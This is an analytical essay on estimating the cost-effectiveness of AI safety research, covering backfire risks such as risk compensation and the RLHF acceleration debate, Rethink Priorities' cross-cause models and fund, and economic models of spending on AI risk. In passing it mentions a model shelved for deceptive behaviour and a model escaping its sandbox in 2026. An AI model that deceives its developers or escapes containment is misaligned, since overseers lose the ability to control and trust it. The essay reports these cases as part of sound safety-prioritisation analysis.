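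Random choice separates cause from signal. If a funder picks by lottery, winning is no evidence of an agenda's promise or of the state of the world, so P(A|B) equals P(A|do(B)). Dynomight accepts that fixes exist but warns that all have drawbacks. A funder unwilling to leave much to chance might randomise one decision in a thousand and cancel the bets on all the others. Traders would then get their money back 999 times out of 1,000 and have little reason to study the question.

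A funder could run a lottery among grant applications, which would not require a market. It could take 200 proposals close to its threshold, fund 100 at random, and count how many in each group reach a stated milestone. Projects that lose the lottery may find money elsewhere, so the comparison would already allow for part of *c*, the share of the effect that would have happened anyway. Estimating how much the milestone changes the probability of catastrophe would still take judgement.

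The main obstacle is the number of projects needed. If 10% of the funded projects and 6% of the others succeed, the difference is 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.8, so the funder could not rule out that the grants had no effect. Reducing the standard error to 1.3 points would take about 900 proposals in each group. At $1 million each, the funded half would cost $900 million, though a large funder might have spent much of that on similar projects anyway.

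## Allowing for the chance that research raises the risk

Nearly all the estimates so far have used a positive value for *f*, the fraction of the addressable risk that a result removes once developers use it. If a result makes catastrophe more likely, *f* is negative, and wider adoption increases the harm.

In *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, Schmied (2026) tentatively estimates about a 60% chance that AI safety work as a whole has been beneficial so far. Schmied also quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who works on AI safety and considers it a great cause, but thinks the odds of doing good are "worse than 51/49". If good and bad effects are the same size, the expected effect is proportional to the difference between their probabilities. A career that would avert 8.7 microdooms if it were certain to help would avert an expected 1.7 with a 60% chance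 of helping, and 0.17 with a 51% chance.

### How research can backfire

A technique developed for alignment can also make AI systems more capable or more profitable, so that dangerous systems arrive sooner and leave less time for all other safety research. Concern about safety can also speed up AI development by bringing in people and money. Schmied notes that training programmes can supply talent for capabilities work, and that AI safety activity contributed to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

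Research can also raise the risk by making a dangerous system safe enough for its developer to release. Suppose a developer would earn $10 billion by releasing a system and lose $200 billion in a disaster, so it releases the system only if the chance of disaster is below 5%. At 10%, it keeps the system off the market. If research cuts the chance to 4%, the developer releases the system, and the risk from release rises from zero to 4%. Research doesn't raise the risk in this way if the developer, or a rival with a similar system, would have released its system anyway.

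Economists call this response risk compensation. Philip Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* (2024) gives the classic example, a 1975 study by Peltzman, which found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. More dangerous use can offset part of a safety gain, all of it, or more than all of it. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces a tool for exploring safety-performance models, treats a partial offset as the usual case. If risk is proportional to capability and a method halves the risk at each level of capability, total risk rises only if developers more than double capability. An all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to release a system, can more easily reverse the benefit.

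*Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that solving a problem company leaders can see may be harmful, because it removes a reason to delay deployment while problems they cannot see remain. On this view, making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. A commenter doubted that visible problems stop anyone from deploying a model, since the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that they can. A quick fix for that model's deceptive behaviour would presumably have let OpenAI release it sooner.

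False reassurance is more dangerous than a real but limited improvement. If a method in the earlier example cuts the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8%, but the developer believes it is now 2%, the developer will release a system with an 8% risk. Some safety research makes such releases less likely. A reply to *Notes on risk compensation* argues that much technical work helps developers form a shared picture of the danger, so the one who sees the least risk is less likely to go ahead.

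Research can also draw people away from better work. If someone leaves a job that would avert 8 microdooms for one that averts 2, the risk ends up 6 microdooms higher than it would have been, even though the new job is useful. A donor who compares the two jobs directly has already counted this loss, and including it in *f* would count it twice. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* (2026) argues that AI companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it benefits them no more than a dollar spent on capabilities, so extra work of the kind they already fund changes little.

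Reducing one risk can increase another. In *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on backfire, Karnofsky worries about AI taking over and about the wrong people taking over, and thinks that making one less likely can make the other more likely. An estimate of how much research lowers total existential risk has to subtract any such increase.

### The dispute over human feedback

The harms and benefits are easiest to compare for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training rewards the first model for answers the second one scores highly. Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, hoping to make progress on harder alignment problems, and defends that choice in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023).

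Defenders of RLHF research argue that researchers can hardly work on the harder problems until a basic method exists. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. Building RLHF also taught researchers how to turn ideas into working systems and showed them which failures occur in practice. Critics reply that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid behaviour that looks bad. Christiano answers that researchers can still train models without it, and that if it didn't exist, companies would have hidden the same problems with cruder fixes.

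On acceleration, Christiano argued that imitation learning, in which a model copies good examples, was almost as good as RLHF commercially, and that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up faster. His "wild" guess was that the RLHF work, together with early language model training at OpenAI, sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

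Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought the effect was much larger. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he estimated that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano credited its training as a conversational assistant for ordinary users, its easy access for many people, and the public's earlier ignorance of how good language models had become.

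Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount than it first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed that the extra money would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT had brought it forward by one to four weeks overall. Habryka thought this money was three to five times as harmful as typical AI investment because more of it would go directly towards AGI.

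The table converts these delays into microdooms on the further assumption that losing a year of preparation raises existential risk by one percentage point, or 10,000 microdooms, and that shorter losses raise it proportionally less.

| Estimate | Time lost | Cost in microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | 4 days | 110 |
| Release of ChatGPT, according to Christiano | 1–4 weeks | 190–770 |
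| Extra investment, with Habryka's multiplier | 3–10 weeks | 580–1,900 |

Even four days add as much risk as 13 careers would avert at 8.7 microdooms each. But if RLHF led to research that lowered existential risk by a fifth of a percentage point, the benefit would outweigh every increase in risk in the table. Christiano doesn't quantify that benefit, so the exchange does not settle whether RLHF did more good than harm.

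Later evidence partly supported Habryka. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically, and Microsoft had apparently trained it to imitate example conversations, without RLHF. Habryka considered Sydney commercially unviable, which would mean that imitation was a poor substitute for RLHF. But this argument relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and one bad product does not show that imitation could not have worked.

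Another critic argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work made no difference. Christiano replied that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters. In an estimate, *c*, the share that would have happened anyway, therefore applies to the harm as well as the benefit. An estimate that discounts the acceleration because others would soon have caused it must also discount the safety research that RLHF made possible.

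Christiano accepts that if this whole approach to alignment cannot work, most of the benefits are not real. Someone who thinks alignment requires replacing deep learning should therefore count little except the harm. The sign of *f* can depend on how difficult alignment is, and an estimate that samples *f* and difficulty independently will miss this.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make the eventual outcome worse by preventing earlier failures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who asks for chalk when she is four feet up. The chalk would help her climb higher before she falls, so she may die instead of breaking a few bones.

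Their argument about AI has four premises:

- a safety failure will happen, meaning an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths;
- the more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome;
- safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure;
- nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, nobody should provide the safety measures. In an invented example, AI passes through three stages, and a failure kills thousands of people at the first, millions at the second and everyone at the third. After any failure, the survivors stop developing AI for good. Without safety measures, the chance of failure is 50% at each of the first two stages and 100% at the third. The measures halve the first two chances.

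| First failure | No measures | Measures that work only at stages 1 and 2 | Measures that also cut failure at stage 3 to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, thousands die | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Stage 2, millions die | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Stage 3, extinction | 25% | 56% | 17% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 39% |

Measures that work only on weaker systems more than double the chance of extinction, because they prevent early disasters that would have stopped development. If the measures also cut the chance of failure at stage 3 below 44%, they reduce the overall chance of extinction. The first premise rules out this reduction because it assumes that some failure is inevitable.

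Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety will ever be good enough. It depends on fallible people and devices. Near-perfect control becomes increasingly hard to achieve, while causing damage takes no precision. Even if safety and danger grow equally fast, danger will sometimes get ahead. If these problems keep the chance of failure at 1% a year or more, the chance of avoiding failure for 300 years is at most 5%. But if the chance of failure starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance of never having one is 98%. The first premise therefore requires the yearly risk to stay above some minimum, and the three reasons make that plausible but don't prove it.

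Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that if damage has a maximum, the argument's second premise holds only until AI is powerful enough to cause that maximum. For someone who counts only extinction, the maximum is human extinction. Once AI can cause it, postponing the failure makes the outcome no worse and gives people more years to live.

Some safety measures also weaken the link between power and damage that the second premise assumes. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher and give her something to grab as she fell. Cappelen and colleagues accept that they could be a great idea, because they could make even a higher fall less harmful. A method for containing a misaligned system might work the same way.

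The argument also depends on early failures stopping or slowing development. If only one early failure in five ended development, measures that work only at the first two stages would raise the chance of extinction from 81% to 90%, a much smaller relative increase than in the table. If early failures never ended it, the measures would save lives at those stages without changing the chance of extinction. OpenAI's pause after a model escaped its sandbox in August 2026 suggests that failures can slow development without killing anyone, though a pause does much less than a permanent stop.

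The argument is strongest against work that prevents minor failures in current systems but will not help with more capable ones. A low or negative *f* may be right for such work. The argument gives little reason to avoid research on methods that would still work when a failure could be existential.

### Putting backfire into a model

In 2023, Rethink Priorities built a model to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. Its default settings gave AI projects a nontrivial chance of backfiring. A forum user listed the settings for a large AI misalignment project as a 97.3% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good and a 30% chance that it is bad, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. This fits the roughly 3% chance of success that commenters and the model's makers discussed.

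If *e* is the chance of any effect, *g* the chance that an effect is good, and *k* the size of the harm relative to the benefit, then

**expected effect = e × (g − (1 − g) × k)**

as a share of the intended effect. The default settings give 0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3), or about 1.6%.

| Harm relative to benefit | Expected effect, as a share of the intended effect |
|---|---|
| No harm | 1.9% |
| 0.3 times | 1.6% |
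| Equal | 1.1% |
| 2.33 times | 0 |
| 3 times | −0.5% |

If an effect has a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, the expected value of the research becomes negative when the harm is more than about 2.33 times the benefit (0.7 ÷ 0.3). With the harm at its default size, the expected value becomes negative when the chance that an effect is good falls below 23%. The 97.3% chance of no effect makes the expected value small but cannot make it negative.

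Rethink Priorities advises users to put very little trust in these defaults, because its team could not agree on better ones. One of the model's makers suggested that a project costing billions of dollars might be more likely to have some effect but less likely to have a good one. Suppose the project had a 10% chance of having an effect, and any effect had a 55% chance of being good. If the harm from a bad effect is 0.3 times the benefit from a good one, the expected effect rises from 1.6% to about 4%. If the harm and benefit are equal, it falls slightly, from 1.1% to 1%, even though the project is almost four times as likely to have an effect.

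When the Monte Carlo model uses 150,000 samples and assumes a long future, its estimate of a project's value can be positive in one run and negative in the next. Suppose the project lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point when it works and raises it by 0.3 points when it backfires. In 150,000 samples, the project would then prevent about 28 extinctions and cause about 4, on average. If one of those four destroys a civilisation that would have spread across the galaxy, the loss can outweigh the gain from all 28. Rethink Priorities found that the results become stable only after billions of samples. An estimate in microdooms largely avoids this problem because it gives every extinction the same weight.

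The samples also treat the inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that the projects' expected value might be hugely negative if they were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity would expand quickly into space.

### Why a cautious funder may refuse

A funder who maximises expected value would support the default project if it were cheap enough, but one who dislikes wasting money or doing harm might refuse it at any price. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* distinguishes several kinds of risk aversion and calculates how each changes the comparison between projects.

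Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used a Twitter poll to decide what counts as moderate risk aversion. About a third of the risk-averse respondents would choose a chance of saving 1,000 lives over saving 10 for certain only if that chance was above 5%. Someone who maximises expected lives saved would accept any chance above 1%.

A simple way to represent this attitude is to raise the probability of doing at least a certain amount of good to a power before multiplying. With a power of 1.54, a 5% chance of saving 1,000 lives is worth about as much as saving 10 for certain. The default project has a worst outcome of −0.3, a 99.19% chance of doing better than that, and a 1.89% chance of achieving the full benefit of 1. Its value to this funder is

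**−0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9919^1.54 + 1 × 0.0189^1.54 ≈ −0.0015**

The funder rejects the project, although its expected value is about +0.016. Without the 0.8% chance that the project does harm, the same calculation gives +0.002 and the funder accepts it. The user who listed the default settings also reported that nearly all of the model's own risk-averse weightings gave negative values.

Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should decide differently, because the project lowers the overall probability of extinction and it doesn't matter to them whether their own money prevented or caused an extinction. Rethink Priorities also treats attitudes to risk as a key uncertainty in the model behind its 2026 fund.

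Supporting many projects can make a cautious funder more willing to take part. With 100 independent projects like the default one, the total effect has about an 85% chance of being good and a 9% chance of being bad. If the projects would all backfire for the same reason, such as by speeding up the release of dangerous systems, spreading the money among them protects the funder much less.

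## Comparing alignment research with other causes

A donor can use basis points of risk reduction to choose between two alignment projects, but not between an alignment project and malaria nets. Health charity evaluators usually count disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which are years of healthy life lost to death or illness. To put alignment research on the same scale, the donor has to estimate how many years of life a catastrophe would destroy. That depends on how long humanity would otherwise last and how many people would be alive.

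The table converts one basis point of extinction risk into life-years, assuming the extinction would happen soon. The last column gives the cost per life-year for a project that averts one basis point per $1 billion spent.

| What extinction would destroy | Life-years lost | Life-years saved by one basis point | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 more years for each person now alive | 320 billion | 32 million | $31 |
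| 150 years with 8 billion people | 1.2 trillion | 120 million | $8 |
| 1,000 years with 10 billion people | 10 trillion | 1 billion | $1 |
| 1 million years with 10 billion people | 10 quadrillion | 1 trillion | 0.1 cents |

A 2023 analysis by Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities implies that malaria nets cost about $52 per DALY averted, so such a project would compete with them even for a donor who cares only about people now alive. But although the research has the same effect on the risk in the first and last rows, it is about 30,000 times as valuable in the last.

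### The risk after this century

How long humanity would last depends on the risks it will face later. Suppose that the chance of extinction is *r* in every century, and that each century humanity survives has a value of *v*. The expected value of the future is then *v* × (1 − *r*) ÷ *r*. If research cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later centuries, *r* cancels out and the gain is simply

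**gain = f × v**

Cutting the risk by a tenth is therefore worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. The research removes ten times as many percentage points at 20% than at 2%, but the future it protects is a tenth as long. On this model, believing that the world is very dangerous gives no extra reason to work on safety. The philosopher David Thorstad uses this result to challenge the astronomical values that some advocates put on reducing existential risk.

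The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that risk is unusually high now, because of AI and other threats, but will fall to almost nothing if humanity survives this period. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in each later one, survivors can expect about 1,000 more centuries. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% then adds an expected 20 centuries, 200 times as many as if the risk were 20% in every later century too. Anyone who values alignment research enormously because of the far future is relying on some version of this hypothesis.

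### The 2023 cross-cause model

Rethink Priorities' 2023 model lets users enter their own yearly risks for the coming millennia. It expresses every project's results as the equivalent of DALYs averted per $1,000.

The existential risk module assumes that a project changes the yearly risk only for a few decades. The software draws 150,000 sets of inputs and randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens in each. In most sets, the project makes no difference because no catastrophe was coming or the project fails to stop one. If the project prevents an extinction, the software adds all the years of human life that follow, and it subtracts them if the project causes one.

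By default, the count stops after 1,000 years and the Earth's capacity limits the population. Users can choose a longer period, in which humanity spreads to other star systems at a constant speed in every direction. The settled volume then grows with the cube of time, so the total number of life-years is proportional to

**speed³ × survival time⁴**

Rethink Priorities found that the value of existential risk work depended most on two inputs, the speed of expansion into space and the time until extinction. Doubling the speed makes the future 8 times as valuable, and doubling the time makes it 16 times as valuable. The value of an individual life made little difference.

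With powers this high, improbable futures dominate the average. Suppose humanity has a 99.9% chance of lasting 1,000 years after it starts to expand and a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. The longer future is a trillion times as valuable, so it accounts for all but about a billionth of the expected value. In the earlier example of a project that prevents or causes extinction in about 32 of the 150,000 samples, there is only a 3% chance that any of the 32 has the longer future. Most runs therefore miss nearly all of the value. A run that includes such a sample gives a huge positive or negative result, so the estimate can change sign between runs.

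Much of the expected value of less speculative projects also came from rare combinations of extreme inputs, and some of these results were too extreme to fit on the model's charts. The upper limit chosen for an uncertain input can therefore decide a comparison, even if the limit is nearly arbitrary. Existential risk projects had the highest expected value in the long term with inputs that Rethink Priorities found plausible, but the organization considered the model inadequate for definitive comparisons.

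### A comparison without the far future

Duffy's analysis avoids most of these problems by counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, with a population and quality of life similar to today's or slightly better. It asks whether a $100 million project to reduce existential risk could compete with other causes even then. Duffy built twelve scenarios by varying the chance that the project has any effect, the chance that an effect is good, the size of a good effect, and the relative size of a bad one. Six of them show the pattern:

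| Scenario | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Basis points per $1 billion if good | Expected basis points per $1 billion | DALYs averted per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 5 | 90% | 55% | 1–10 | 1.5 | 200 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 50–150 | 72 | 8,525 |

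The Against Malaria Foundation, which buys malaria nets, averts 19.1 DALYs per $1,000 in the same analysis. For a funder who maximises expected value, each expected basis point averted per $1 billion is worth about 120 DALYs per $1,000, so a project matches malaria nets if it averts about 0.16 basis points per $1 billion. To be ten times as good, it has to avert about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion. Duffy uses a factor of ten as the test because the estimates are too rough for smaller differences to mean much.

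Most estimates for alignment research are well above the 1.5 threshold. The next table compares some of the earlier estimates with malaria nets. It uses Duffy's value for a basis point and, for Hazem's calculator, an assumed cost of $720,000 for 3.6 years of work.

| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | Value compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| Hazem's original inputs | 0.13 | 0.8 times |
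| Hazem's inputs with the starting risk corrected to 25% | 4.3 | 26 times |
| Logarithmic curve, field of 2,000 people | 43 | 270 times |
| Cook and Corlouer's spending model | 370 | 2,300 times |

Someone who accepts any of the last three estimates can prefer alignment research to malaria nets without valuing distant generations. But Duffy judged the three scenarios with an expected reduction above 50 basis points per $1 billion implausible, because they exceed even the more optimistic projections by people who work on existential risk. The logarithmic curve comes close to that level, and Cook and Corlouer's result is far above it. This is a reason to doubt the 20-point total reduction assumed for the logarithmic curve and the guessed S-curve behind Cook and Corlouer's result.

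Risk aversion can reverse the comparison with malaria nets. Scenarios 4 and 5 have nearly the same expected value, but if the project has an effect, the chance that the effect is bad is 45% in scenario 5 and 10% in scenario 4. If a funder is even slightly averse to wasting money or doing harm, scenario 5 becomes worse than doing nothing. Scenario 4 still has positive value if the aversion is small to moderate, though it may no longer be ten times as good as malaria nets. The same happens with scenarios 9 and 7. For a risk-averse funder, evidence that a project is unlikely to backfire can matter more than evidence that its benefit would be large.

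Some funders would count a lower probability of catastrophe as a success, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. This makes them less reluctant to fund existential risk work. Even when Duffy gave extra weight to the worst possible changes in risk, projects kept a high value for these funders if they had a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that the effect was good.

Counting animals raises the required risk reduction much further. Rethink Priorities compares species by their welfare range, roughly how good or bad an animal's life can be relative to a human's. Duffy's main figures give hens an average welfare range of 0.29 and a probability of about 90% that they are sentient. On those figures, campaigns to get hens out of cages avert the equivalent of 1,132 DALYs per $1,000. An existential risk project would need to reduce risk by about 10 basis points per $1 billion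 to match them and by nearly 100 to be ten times as cost-effective.

If hens' welfare range is only 0.01 to 0.04, the campaigns avert 73 DALYs per $1,000, and an alignment project can match them by lowering the probability of catastrophe by about 0.6 basis points per $1 billion. At the corrected version of Hazem's estimate, 4.3 basis points, a project would be more cost-effective than hen campaigns with this lower welfare range but less cost-effective with the higher one, and alignment research cannot settle which range is right.

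### The Cross-Cause Fund

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a new model to divide them among eight other funds. Two of these cover global health and lead poisoning, three cover animals, and three cover nuclear weapons, biological threats and AI. The AI money goes to Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund. That fund supports AI safety in general, so the model's score for it is not an estimate for alignment research alone. Anyone can run a version of the model with their own assumptions using the Donor Compass tool.

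Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* sets out the steps. The team first simulates each fund's effects thousands to millions of times, in units that suit its work, such as years of human life or years of chicken suffering averted. It then defines several worldviews. Each worldview has moral weights for the different kinds of benefit, weights for six periods from the next few years to more than 500 years away, and a risk profile, which is a rule for turning a spread of possible results into one number. In the worked examples of Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works*, based on data from March 2026, a fund's score for one kind of benefit is

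**score = moral weight × sum over periods of (benefit in the period × weight of the period)**

One example worldview gives full weight to the next five years and a weight of 0.1 to everything after 500 years. Under this worldview, the years of life that GiveWell's fund saves are worth about 12,900 points. Reduced disability and higher incomes bring the fund's total to about 20,000.

Rethink Priorities' *Data Viewer (user guide) for Donor Compass and Cross-Cause Fund* defines the risk profiles. The neutral profile uses the ordinary average. An upside-sceptical profile discounts the most favourable results, a downside-critical profile multiplies every harm by five, and a combined profile does both. Another approach gives less weight to benefits and more weight to harms as they get larger.

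The model then allocates the budget a few million dollars at a time. Each instalment goes to the fund with the highest score, and that fund's score falls as it receives money, because the best opportunities are funded first. With $10 million and a risk-neutral worldview that values only humans, all the money goes to Sentinel Bio, the biosecurity fund. With $100 million, Sentinel Bio gets $60 million and the nuclear fund gets $40 million. The AI fund gets nothing in either case, because its initial score is about a tenth of theirs.

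| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.18 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.21 × 10^29 |
| Frontier AI | 1.10 × 10^30 | −2.71 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The largest scores come almost entirely from the period after 500 years, in which the biosecurity and nuclear funds each save about 10^32 life-years per $1 million. Even if $1 million were certain to prevent extinction, the future would have to contain about 10^32 life-years for that figure to be right. Ten billion people living on Earth for a billion years would add up to only 10^19, so the scores depend on futures in which humanity spreads far beyond the Earth.

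For someone who accepts the risk-neutral scores, estimates of how much AI safety work lowers the risk hardly affect the comparison with global health, because the AI fund could be 10^25 times less effective and still beat GiveWell. The estimates do matter for choosing among the AI, nuclear and biosecurity funds, and under worldviews that give no weight to the distant future.

### Why the AI fund's score changes sign

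The upside-sceptical profile gives full weight to simulated outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile. For an outcome at a higher percentile *p*,

**weight = e^(−(ln 100 ÷ 1.5) × (p − 97.5))**

The weight falls to 1% at the 99th percentile and to nearly zero by the 99.9th. Harmful outcomes keep their full weight, however extreme they are.

If a project has less than a 2.5% chance of success, all its successes are in the part of the distribution that this profile discounts. Under the 2023 model's default settings, a large AI project has a 1.89% chance of achieving its full benefit and a 0.81% chance of doing harm 0.3 times as large. The profile cuts the weight of the benefit to less than a thirtieth but does not discount the harm, so the expected effect changes from +1.6% of the full benefit to −0.2%. Discounting extreme harms in the same way as extreme benefits would make it positive again, at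 about 0.05%.

Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the most likely outcome is slightly harmful. But scores can be negative even when the most likely outcome is no effect, as in the 2023 settings. Without the rare benefits, a rare harm is enough to bring the average below zero.

The AI fund's negative score is also about 25 times as large as its positive one. The two scores imply that the most favourable outcomes add about 2.8 × 10^31 to the risk-neutral score, while all the others together subtract nearly 2.7 × 10^31. The AI fund's gains are more than twice as large as the biosecurity fund's, but its harms cancel about 96% of them, compared with about 4% for the biosecurity fund.

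The AI fund's low risk-neutral score is thus a small difference between two very large numbers. If the harms were about 4% larger, that score would be negative too. A few extreme samples may also account for most of both numbers, as they did in the 2023 model. If so, the score could change considerably by chance. Neither the score of 1.10 × 10^30 nor the fund's rank below biosecurity is therefore good evidence about the value of AI safety work. Anyone who wants to improve this estimate should probably start with how likely backfire is and how much harm it would do.

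### Combining worldviews

A donor who is unsure which risk profile is right can combine them, but the method matters as much as the probabilities. In one of Rethink Priorities' examples, the donor gives 80% credence to the upside-sceptical profile and 20% to the risk-neutral one. If the donor splits the $10 million between each profile's top-scoring fund in proportion to credence, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio gets $2 million. The donor could instead maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means averaging each fund's scores, weighted by credence, and giving everything to the fund with the highest average. Sentinel Bio then gets the full $10 million, because a fifth of its risk-neutral score of 1.12 × 10^31 is still far larger than any score GiveWell can reach.

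The AI fund does much worse when the donor averages scores across worldviews. Its average score becomes negative once the donor gives the upside-sceptical worldview more than about 4% credence, while the biosecurity fund's stays positive until about 96%. If the donor instead gives each worldview its own share of the budget, a little scepticism can't rule out the AI fund, because only the sceptical worldview's share goes elsewhere.

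At its launch, the Cross-Cause Fund used 14 worldviews and a weighted average of the allocations from nine methods, including Nash bargaining, which treats the worldviews as parties negotiating over the budget. Rethink Priorities now uses six methods. It has also replaced the single weight for each period with two, one for effects that may fade and one for effects whose direction nobody can judge. It keeps a public log of such changes.

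According to a commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement, the launch allocation assumed a budget of $200 million and gave 46% to animal welfare. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, reports that the first distribution was more than $700,000. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* expresses the least confidence in the split among the AI, nuclear and biosecurity funds, because it depends on how much extinction risk comes from each source. The model can therefore be a reasonable guide to total spending on catastrophic risks but not much help in deciding how much of it should go to AI.

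### Objections to the fund

Chris Leong, commenting on the launch, doubted that so much money should go to animal welfare when AI may transform the world and make today's charities irrelevant. Marcus Davis of Rethink Priorities replied that the model already cut the value of all non-AI work by 40% for this reason. Davis chose 40% after informally asking several people, some at AI companies, and wanted a more rigorous figure. But raising the cut to 90% gave little extra money to AI and reduced the total for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applied to the nuclear and biosecurity funds.

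That result makes sense because the allocation does not depend only on cost-effectiveness. Under a worldview that rules out AI safety because it might do harm, AI safety still gets no funding when the alternatives get worse, as long as they remain better than nothing. Rethink Priorities concludes from its analysis that moral weights for animals, attitudes to risk and doubts about predicting long-term effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness.

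Another commenter, Clara Torres Latorre, asked whether the results would be very sensitive to giving the period after 500 years any weight. Duffy confirmed that they could be. Duffy also acknowledged that the model largely adopts the time of perils hypothesis, partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because the hypothesis is common among people who work on these risks. Duffy called this a weakness, since risk might stay level or rise and fall repeatedly.

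Rethink Priorities' main protection against this error is its mix of worldviews. At the launch, five of the 14 worldviews, with 30% of the total credence, gave no weight to anything more than 100 years away. This limits how much money depends on the hypothesis, but the other worldviews still use scores that assume it. Duffy has suggested discounting each future year separately, so that effects a million years away would count for much less than effects 501 years away. A steep enough discount could remove most of the 10^32 life-years and make the estimated reduction in risk matter again.

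Vasco Grilo objected that if the model includes effects after 500 years, it should also include the effects of farming reforms on soil animals such as ants and termites, because those effects are no more uncertain. Duffy answered that researchers have established ways of modelling extinction risk, and that people in the field at least agree that preventing extinction is good. His second point is weaker for AI than for other risks, because people who agree that extinction would be bad still disagree about whether AI safety work has made it less likely. By the fund's own figures, the harms from such work nearly cancel the benefits.

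Nick Laing was more concerned that the people who built the model had to make many subjective decisions and seemed to come mostly from animal welfare and catastrophic risk research. Davis disputed that description of the team and asked critics to point to specific inputs, since Rethink Priorities publishes them. Publishing the inputs helps critics more with moral weights, which any reader can judge, than with the chance that an AI grant backfires, where outsiders have no better evidence than the team.

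The figures for other causes also rely on guesses. Grilo asked why an estimate for cage-free campaigns used the average effect of past spending, when a donor needs to know the effect of the next dollar. Duffy agreed that the marginal effect is the right measure, but said Rethink Priorities had found only averages. To allow for this, the team had cut the estimate from one of its two sources by 70%, which was a rough guess. It arrived at about 10 hens helped per dollar, with a range from 3.6 to 29. That range spans a factor of eight, while the estimates for alignment research in the comparison with malaria nets span a factor of almost 3,000.

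## Working out what a society should pay to reduce the risk

Economists who study AI risk estimate how much a society should spend on reducing it. They use the method governments use for road safety and air pollution, which puts a price on small changes in people's risk of death. This method produces very large budgets, even though it counts only people alive now.

### What a government pays to save a life

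If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra pay people get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies rely more on surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

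In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. If the danger lies somewhere in the next 20 years, that comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't argue that 4% was the right amount.

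The $100,000 is the price of removing the risk completely. How much a society should spend depends on how much of the risk each dollar removes. The method also assumes that losing everyone is as bad as the individual losses added together, but people reveal how much they value their lives by accepting small risks that leave everyone else alive.

### Jones's model

In the model, a typical person with income *y* chooses how much to spend on safety, *x*, and consumes the rest, *c*. A single extinction risk, δ(*x*), hits at the end of a period of about ten years. The person maximises

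**u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V**

where *u* is the satisfaction from consumption, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts the future by 1% a year. At the best level of spending, another dollar of safety is worth exactly as much as another dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × remaining risk × value of life**

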